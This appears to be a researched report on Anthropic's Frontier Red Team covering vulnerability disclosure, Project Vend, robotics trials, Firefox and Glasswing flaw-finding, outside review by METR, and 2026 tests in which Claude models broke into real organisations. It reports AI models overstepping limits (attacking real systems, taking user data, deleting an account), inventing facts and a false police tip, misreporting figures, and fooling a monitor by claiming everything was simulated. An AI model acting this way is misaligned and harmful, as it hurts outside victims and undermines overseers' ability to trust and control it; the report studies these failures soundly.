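Suppose Anthropic reports a flaw on 1 March. If the maintainers release a fix on 21 March, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day and publish the full details on 5 May. If they never fix it, the flaw becomes public on 30 May, or on 13 June with the extension.

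The 45 days give users time to install the repair. But as Xiao and colleagues explain, attackers can learn where to look by comparing the old program with the repaired one. An AI model that does this quickly could produce a working attack long before Anthropic publishes anything. The wait therefore protects users less as models improve, and Anthropic may eventually do more good by publishing early to help defenders. The rules allow early publication during an attack.

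Confidentiality agreements can also delay publication. The companies that received early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing had asked for confidentiality. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May 2026 so that the companies could share important findings more widely, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

### The dashboard

Anthropic tracks its reports of open-source flaws on a public dashboard. It had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects when it announced the dashboard on 22 May 2026, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of repairs for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent (Anthropic, 2026).

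Claude finds possible flaws much faster than people can check them. By November it had found 37,966. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through the firms. The gap of about 4,100 includes bugs that others had already reported, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them, so most of what it is holding back in software is a backlog.

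Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports, 63 percent of the total, to maintainers without the outside firms' check, and warns that they may contain false alarms. Under its rules, a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding before Anthropic reports it. Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed others. Still, maintainers can infer little from the firms' high success rate about the reports the firms didn't review.

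#### Is Anthropic keeping to its deadlines?

In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck found 10 flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. Another 168 were due to reach the deadline within 30 days. VulnCheck also noticed that a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only one Anthropic had identified by public number in its first Glasswing report, was missing from the record. It was on the dashboard by November.

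By then, the 90-day deadline had passed for all 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs were for those flaws, 967 would still be unrepaired, less any duplicates and false alarms. By default, Anthropic should have made them public. Its headline figures don't show how many it has published, but it had listed the CVE numbers of only 95 of the 230 findings (CVE is the standard public catalogue of software flaws). Some of the others were still within their deadlines or not yet published in the catalogue.

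Anthropic may have good reason to publish late. Publishing hundreds of flaws before a few overworked maintainers can repair them could expose many users to attack. Waiting is also risky, since another AI model could find the same flaws. Google and Microsoft clashed over this choice in 2015, when Google disclosed a flaw under a rigid 90-day policy, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic can move deadlines in difficult cases under its own rules and promises an explanation "as appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion.

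#### Fingerprints of secret findings

Anthropic also lets outsiders check that it hasn't rewritten a finding while keeping it secret. For each secret finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Changing even one letter of the description produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the text from the hash.

At first, the public sees only the hash and a date. After Anthropic tells the maintainers, it adds the flaw's severity. When the deadline passes, Anthropic publishes the project's name and the type of flaw, usually with the original text, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how.

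A match shows that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic posted the hash. It doesn't prove when Claude found the flaw, because the date comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the hash. It also can't reveal findings that Anthropic never listed.

In November, Anthropic lowered three of the totals, including the number of flaws reported, because many of the reports duplicated its other findings. It keeps the hashes of withdrawn findings on the list, so outsiders can at least see that it has dropped something.

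### Talks, television and Congress

Lucas's talk at DEF CON in August 2025 was the team's first public appearance at the conference. He said that AI agents were already better at simulated attacks than many security specialists realised, and that defenders should use them too. Hackers were a useful audience because they could try this themselves.

The team has also sought a wider audience. Graham's CV lists features on 60 Minutes and in the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. He says he frequently briefs allied governments too. Officials may hear things in these briefings that the team would not publish.

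On 17 December 2025, Graham testified to two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee. The committee had first asked for Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). It wanted to hear about the spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party.

Graham said Claude had done about 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on roughly 30 organisations, only a few of which succeeded. He also described Claude's failures, such as inventing passwords and claiming successes it hadn't had. He did not name the targets. Anthropic had notified the affected organisations and was sharing technical signs of the attacks with partners, including other AI companies with which it had agreements.

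In his written statement, Graham made four main requests:

- Congress should put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests Claude before release under a voluntary agreement, on a legal footing. The largest developers should also disclose how they test for national-security risks and what they find.
- AI companies and the government should have better channels for sharing information about attacks.
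- Developers should make their models useful to defenders and get the models into their hands.
- The United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

At the hearing, he asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" to warn the government and said companies also needed ways to warn one another, Axios reported.

The first three requests follow fairly directly from the team's work. On chips, Graham argued that Anthropic could detect the campaign only because the attackers had to use an American model. If China had equally good models of its own, he said, American companies "simply won't see the attacks coming". But the campaign shows only that the attackers chose Claude. Graham himself wrote that many existing models could soon carry out such an attack, so chip controls might preserve the ability to detect these attacks for only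 a short time.

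## How did its remit widen from 2025?

In 2025, the Frontier Red Team began putting Claude to work in everyday settings, where it first ran a shop and then helped people program a robot. The team also began using its hacking tests to find flaws for other people to repair. By late 2026, it was building tools that could let outsiders check software and AI models themselves, while Anthropic continued to test its new models before release.

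### A shop run by Claude

An AI model that could reliably earn money could finance criminals or, in the longer term, acquire resources without human oversight. Most of the team's early autonomy tests lasted hours at most, whereas a business runs for weeks and its mistakes have lasting effects. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had already built a simulated vending business to test models, and the team wanted to know how Claude would do with real customers.

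Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month that spring. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets of goods and a self-checkout. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could search the web, and it had a way to keep notes because a month of records would not fit in its working memory. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claude.

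Claude did some parts of the job. It found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, took up an employee's suggestion to offer pre-orders and refused to help people make harmful substances. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

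Staff also talked Claude into discounts. It gave 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, a snack bought for $3.00 and priced at $3.75 would sell for $2.81, a loss of 19 cents. After an employee questioned the policy, Claude announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its steepest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claude bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them below cost.

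On 31 March, Claude invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It went back to normal after wrongly deciding that someone had altered it for an April Fool's joke. Anthropic never found out what had triggered the episode.

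Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire" Claude to run a shop, but it still thought AI middle managers were plausibly coming, because better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes. One month in one office is weak evidence for that forecast. The customers also started trying to make Claude misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so the trial was useful for finding weaknesses but a poor guide to how Claude would do with ordinary customers.

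### The shop improves

The team and Andon Labs then gave the shop better tools and newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claude could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before replying to a request. According to Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, the business opened branches in New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

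Claude also got a manager, an AI agent named Seymour Cash, which was less successful. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target and gave the shortfall as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic thought the manager had many of the same blind spots as the shopkeeper because both ran on the same model, which suggests that one copy of a model may be a poor supervisor for another.

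Staff could still fool both agents. The two were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claude offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on votes it had no evidence for. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try, and they too found ways to get things for free.

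It is hard to attribute the improvement to any one cause, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, and the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic found that forcing Claude to follow procedures was among the most useful changes, which suggests that part of the gain came from people managing Claude better. Claude had become much better at serving honest customers, but dishonest ones could still exploit its eagerness to please.

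### A robot dog

Project Vend depended on people to move the goods. In August 2025, the Frontier Red Team ran an uplift study, like its biology trials, to test how much Claude helped people work with robots. It randomly divided eight Anthropic researchers and engineers with little robotics experience into two groups of four and gave each group a four-legged robot. Both groups had one day to make their robot fetch a beach ball, but only one group could use Claude.

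The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and write their own control program. Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot, where the other team believed incorrect advice online and gave up on the easiest method. The team without Claude was faster at a few things, including writing its control program, but that program showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video.

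Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, but the team with Claude came close. That team also nearly ran its robot into the other team's table after telling it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds.

With only two teams, one quick or slow person could have changed the result. The organisers eventually gave the struggling team a hint, which made Claude's advantage look smaller. But that team's members used Claude every day at work and felt disoriented without it, which probably made the advantage look larger than it would be for most people.

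#### Claude without the team

Before the experiment, the team found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model it used, could not do the tasks alone. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that "uplift often precedes autonomy", meaning that models can often soon do alone what they now help people do. It expected models that could work with unfamiliar hardware to arrive "soon", but gave no date.

The team repeated the experiment the next year with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human teammates. A researcher connected the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved Claude's commands. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report the average of three trials:

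| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Claude alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both human teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four and one more | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the first four tasks, Claude was about 19 times as fast as the people who had used its predecessor. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress.

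The comparison overstates Claude's ability because the people it was compared with were beginners. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed a robot to fetch the ball autonomously, which Claude still could not do. Claude got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with too little control. The tasks also used a finished robot that could already walk. The result supports the forecast for connecting to a machine and writing software for it, but is much weaker evidence about delicate physical work.

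### Rehearsing attacks on a water plant

The team's early cyber tests measured what an attacker could do with Claude. In summer 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used the same abilities to help defenders. The lab runs a simulated water treatment plant for the US government's cybersecurity agency. Its staff rehearse a known attack on the plant, change the defences, then repeat the attack to see whether the change worked.

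The laboratory's researchers built software that let Claude Sonnet 4 turn plain-language instructions into a chain of attack steps. According to Anthropic, they estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours, but they did not test this in a timed comparison with human experts.

During one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude used a different known method that the researchers had not supplied. This ability would also help a real attacker. Anthropic provided the model, and the laboratory provided the simulated plant and the specialists, which a small team at an AI company could hardly have assembled itself.

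### How a test became a repair job

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. To make a harder test, the team collected old flaws in Firefox, one of the most thoroughly checked open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced many of them, but its training text might have described them, so Ben Asher and colleagues asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

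Claude reported the first flaw after 20 minutes, in the part of the browser that runs code from websites. It could have let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory. Three Anthropic researchers checked the flaw before the team sent it to Mozilla with a suggested repair. Meanwhile, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked the team to send everything it had without checking each case first.

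The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* confirms that 22 were security flaws, 14 of them serious, and that Firefox 148 fixed all 22. The other 90 were ordinary bugs, most of which Mozilla had also fixed. Mozilla said that AI-generated reports had often wasted its engineers' time, but that the team's reports came with small test cases that made them easy to verify.

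Graham told Axios that Firefox was chosen because security researchers had examined it for decades, so any serious flaw Claude found there would be strong evidence of where its abilities were heading (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

The team also tested Claude's ability to attack by asking it to write programs that used the flaws to read and change a file on the target computer. Claude succeeded with two flaws after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both attacks worked only in a version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage, because Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. They did not expect this to last very long.

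### Claude Mythos Preview

The gap narrowed within weeks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw that could be used to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that developers have since fixed both problems.

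Mozilla used an early version of the model on Firefox, and the Firefox 150 release fixed 271 of the flaws the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them serious, 80 moderate and 11 minor. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the total as over ten times what Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

This comparison overstates the model's contribution. By April, Mozilla had its own system, which ran many copies of a model on separate files and required each copy to confirm any suspected flaw by running a test. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both better models and better techniques for using them. Mozilla also rates a flaw as serious if it causes certain kinds of crash, without checking whether anyone could exploit it.

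The numbers come from Mozilla, which makes the software, rather than from Anthropic. Mozilla also published details of a dozen of the flaws so that others could judge them. One was 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code to repair the backlog. The red team received credit for three separate flaws that it had reported earlier.

Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that attackers had always had the advantage because they needed only one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. It thought cheap, thorough searches could end that advantage. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concluded that the number of flaws was finite. The argument is strongest for a browser with a large staff and automatic updates. Mozilla also acknowledged that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, and that new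 flaws might then appear as fast as anyone could find old ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. It started with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The project is company-wide, and the red team contributed tests of the model and technical reports on the findings.

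By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. The total of 10,000 is Anthropic's own, and the company gave few details because most of the flaws were still open. It did publish more about a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, and it has since updated those numbers:

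| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |

All of these are Anthropic's figures too. Known repairs rose from about 6 percent of reported flaws to about 12 percent.

Open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14 percent. Anthropic did not give a repair rate for its partners. News coverage has sometimes confused the partners' findings with the open-source scan. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that developers had patched only 14 percent of the 10,000 flaws by 22 May, but that percentage matches the repair rate for the 530 open-source flaws.

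#### Why so few repairs?

Most open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By its count, high- and critical-severity flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies that can repair their own code patch flaws faster. Anthropic said customers of Claude Security, its product for scanning a company's own software, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

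Anthropic may also be missing some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them, but that can explain at most part of the gap. Security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

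About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, the security company that had earlier checked Anthropic's deadlines, compared the dashboard with the detailed list behind it. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while the list showed 202. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings.

Garrity also found that Claude overstated the severity of the flaws. Among those that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. This affects Anthropic's headline numbers, because the company used Claude's ratings to sort the open-source findings. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62.4 percent of the high and critical ratings they checked. At that rate, about 3,870 of the 6,202 possible flaws that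 Claude had rated high or critical would be real and that severe.

Garrity still considered AI valuable for finding flaws, and the detailed evidence from Mozilla supports him. It is much harder to know how many of the thousands of unreported open-source findings would matter to an attacker, and most of them don't help defenders until someone checks and fixes them.

Giving more defenders access also creates a risk, because each additional partner could lose control of its access. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos in April.

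### OSS Scanner

In late 2026, the team offered what it had learned from Glasswing through OSS Scanner, a service that looks for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic describes the service as opt-in, which avoids part of the earlier problem because maintainers who ask for a scan are more likely to have time for the results. But it does not give them more programmers, and the maintainers with the least time may be the least likely to sign up.

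The team has also worked on repairing flaws. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude writes better patches when it can check its work with a separate program. The program first tries to trigger the original flaw, then runs the software's ordinary tests to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The researchers still told maintainers to review such a patch as carefully as one from any other outside contributor.

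### Proofs that a computer can check

Finding flaws one at a time never proves that none are left. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program always has a certain property. If a program copies text into a space that holds 64 characters, for instance, a tester can try texts of 10, 64 and 65 characters, but a proof can cover texts of every length. A computer checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the reasoning of the person or model that wrote it.

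Such proofs have usually taken specialists so long that few programs have them. In 2026, the team reported that it had used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) in a few weeks. If this works as widely as the team hopes, maintainers could rule out whole kinds of flaws instead of waiting for a model to find each one. But people still have to choose the right property to prove, because a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory doesn't show that it checks passwords correctly.

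The team has also applied cryptography to AI models. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone has done a calculation correctly, which others can check without seeing the secret data used in it. The team's system, FlashProve, is meant to produce these proofs for large language models. An AI company could use them to show a regulator that a certain model gave a certain answer, without handing over the model's weights. Such proofs usually take far more computing power than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle with large models, and Anthropic describes its work only as progress.

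Governments also need to know what models outside Anthropic's control can do. The team has studied GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters. Anthropic had predicted in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Testing rival models is the most direct way to check that prediction, and it helps show how long defenders have to make repairs before attackers get the same abilities.

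### New words in the mission statement

In 2025, Anthropic wrote that the team analysed AI's implications for "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and autonomous systems". By November 2026, the team's page listed "cybersecurity, national security, and autonomous systems". Building prototype defences had also become part of the team's stated mission, alongside finding evidence of risks.

The 2025 statement already described national security as the subject of the whole blog, with biosecurity as one part. Moving it into the list of subjects let the list cover work such as the team's 2026 tests of conventional weapons and surveillance, which fitted none of the three older subjects. The change also made biology less visible, although biological weapons are a matter of national security.

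Anthropic's job adverts from 2025 suggest that the team handed some of its biology work to Safeguards, but whether it did remains unclear. The addition of defences to its remit is easier to interpret, because the team had already been working on them for more than a year.

### Do defences help or hinder testing?

The Firefox project is the best evidence that building defences makes the team better at testing. Claude was looking for unknown flaws, so it could not have learned the answers from its training text. Mozilla's engineers judged the results better than an automatic score could, and told the team which crashes mattered. Anthropic then used the flaws in a new test of Claude's ability to attack, and later used Firefox again to test Mythos 5.1.

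The worry is that the same people have to check flaws and test new models. Newton Cheng, Daniel Freeman and Keane Lucas were three of the five people who wrote the Firefox report, and Cheng and Freeman had led the cybersecurity and autonomy tests in 2024. The three made up about a fifth of a team of 15. Checking flaws is slow, and there is more of it each time the model improves, while each new release needs testing by a fixed date. Subjects without a popular defensive project, such as biology, could easily get less attention.

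There is little sign so far that the defensive work has held back the team's work on autonomy. Freeman also co-wrote the report on the second robot experiment, published three months after the Firefox report. In 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a separate cybersecurity team within the red team, and outside firms did most of the checking of open-source findings. But Anthropic has not published how the team divides its time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the defensive work delayed tests or reduced what they covered.

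How much work the red team has depends a good deal on whether someone else takes over. After about two weeks of scanning by the red team, Mozilla built its own system, and its engineers kept finding flaws. Few open-source projects have staff like Mozilla's, and Anthropic has yet to check or report tens of thousands of findings from its scan of those projects.

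## Who checks the team's work?

Other Anthropic employees check the Frontier Red Team's work first. Outside the company, government institutes in Britain and the United States test some of the same models, and METR reviews some of Anthropic's written risk assessments. These outsiders all need Anthropic's cooperation to see the evidence. In 2026, four cybersecurity evaluations went wrong when Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest case.

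### The case against self-testing

Anthropic sells the product that the team tests, and it keeps much of the evidence secret to avoid helping attackers. An outsider who doubts a result usually can't repeat the test.

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He has warned about motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for the conclusion they already want. They can do this without being dishonest. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 80 points on a test. A tester who hopes to see it released can simply accept a score of 78, but may decide after a score of 82 that the graders were too generous.

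Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that anyone can test such systems safely and effectively. Independent testers would be less biased than Anthropic's, but if he is right, they could still miss a danger or cause an accident while looking for it.

Organisations that rate AI companies have put Anthropic ahead of its rivals but still given it low marks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored Anthropic's risk management at 35 percent in July 2025 and called that "weak". The Future of Life Institute gave the company a C+ that December. Both graded the company as a whole, so their marks are little evidence of whether a particular biology or hacking test was any good.

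Graham accepts part of the criticism by asking Congress to make disclosure compulsory and to give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, a legal footing. These measures would help with the problem Hobbhahn raised but do less about Russell's, because a government tester with full access can also fail to think of the right test.

### Who builds the tests, and who judges them?

Anthropic often names outside partners when it describes its tests, but many of them help produce the evidence and don't judge its conclusions. The most important in cybersecurity is Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when it tested the Claude 4 models in 2025. It builds simulated networks and hacking scenarios and helps run some of the tests.

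| Organisation | Role | What it has been able to see |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Runs its own tests | Claude with safeguards reduced or removed |
| CAISI | Runs its own tests | Claude before release, with and without safeguards |
| METR | Reviews risk assessments and runs its own tests | Anything from a single internal report to company data and staff interviews |
| Irregular | Builds hacking tests and helps run them | Records of tests in its own environments |
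| SecureBio and Deloitte | Helped design biology tests; Deloitte also graded plans | The questions and plans they worked on |

Anthropic has said that its partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone and provide "independent, third-party assessments" of its models. The variety is useful, but a firm that supplies tests has a commercial reason to keep its customer happy, and it may never see the rest of the evidence behind a release.

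AISI and CAISI are better placed to contradict Anthropic because they design and run their own tests. But their early access to Claude depends on voluntary agreements, and neither can stop a release.

### METR's reviews

METR has published the most detailed outside criticism of Anthropic's risk assessments. It is funded by donations and says it takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic could easily stop inviting METR to review its assessments, which gives METR some reason to stay on good terms.

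METR's reviews have nevertheless become more critical. In 2025, it found the evidence in Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 clear and reasonably complete, but thought that some conclusions might be overconfident. In March 2026, it found weak reasoning in several parts of the equivalent report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main worry was that the model might have noticed that Anthropic was testing its behaviour.

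Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its claim of a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reached this conclusion even though Anthropic had shown it extra material that the public couldn't see. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed.

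#### How much METR could see

METR's access has varied widely. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic and three other companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, according to METR (2026).

The October review of misalignment was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

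In November, METR published the results of about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. It compared the public version of the August Risk Report with a private one and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

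Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further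 and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

These disagreements are good evidence that METR reaches its own conclusions, and they show what a reader of Anthropic's public reports can miss. But all of the reviews cover sabotage, misalignment or automated research, so they provide little reassurance about the team's biology tests, where the harmful details are hardest to share.

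Outsiders also depend on Anthropic to report its own mistakes. In August 2026 the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still called the risk low.

### Four tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, then found a fourth in August. Irregular had built the tests in all four cases, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

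| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How Claude treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | It read one person's private information and changed a system's settings | As part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | It took a company's user data and deleted an account | As a real company, but it carried on |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Its malicious code ran on 15 real systems, and it got into a security company's database | As part of a simulation |
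| Internal research model | 1 | It broke into third-party systems | As part of a simulation, until it realised the target was real and stopped |

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, which Claude was supposed to solve inside a closed network. Several things had gone wrong in the set-up:

- The machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.
- Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude had a reason to think that real systems were part of the exercise.
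- The prompt did not say which systems Claude could attack.
- Neither company had checked the connection carefully enough beforehand, and nobody was watching for this kind of problem while the tests ran.

Claude also ran without the filters that protect the public versions, as is usual in capability tests. Without them, almost the only protection for outsiders was supposed to be a closed network, but the network was open.

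In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to quit eight times but couldn't because of another configuration fault, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. It then looked for some other way to finish, and the session ended only when the model reached its usage limit.

Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. When Anthropic disclosed the cases, it could reach two of the first three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

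Checking a sample of the records afterwards was a poor substitute for live monitoring. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1 percent sample of those runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 percent sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

### How the first search missed a case

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. It tried to collect every test run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and used AI agents to search the large volume of records. But the search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the January incident was in that set.

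Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, so the outside investigation exposed a mistake before METR had published anything. If Anthropic had relied on its July search, it would probably have kept telling the public that there were three incidents.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included all of the Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations outside cybersecurity, records from training and the logs of AI agents working under other agents. A preliminary scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them.

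Anthropic reported on 9 September that the second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is much stronger than July's because the search no longer required guessing which tests had been online, though Claude still had to judge what it read.

Anthropic found this weakness when it tried one of its existing monitors, which also used a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning included the claim that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic did not say whether the 481-million search had the same problem.

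The search also did not rule out less serious cases. In October, Anthropic reported further unauthorised actions by Claude on real websites, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while demonstrating how to use web pages. The message went into a spam folder. Anthropic said the cases had limited effects and did not involve customer data or its own internal systems.

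### Was the set-up or the model to blame?

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought Claude had attacked real systems because Claude believed they were simulated. Six weeks later, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Thezvi reports that Amodei has since accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the similar account it gave Congress.

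Anthropic changed its mind after experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. The researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and altered what it could see. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm 17 percent of the time, up from 10 percent, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the researchers told it plainly that its actions would affect the real internet.

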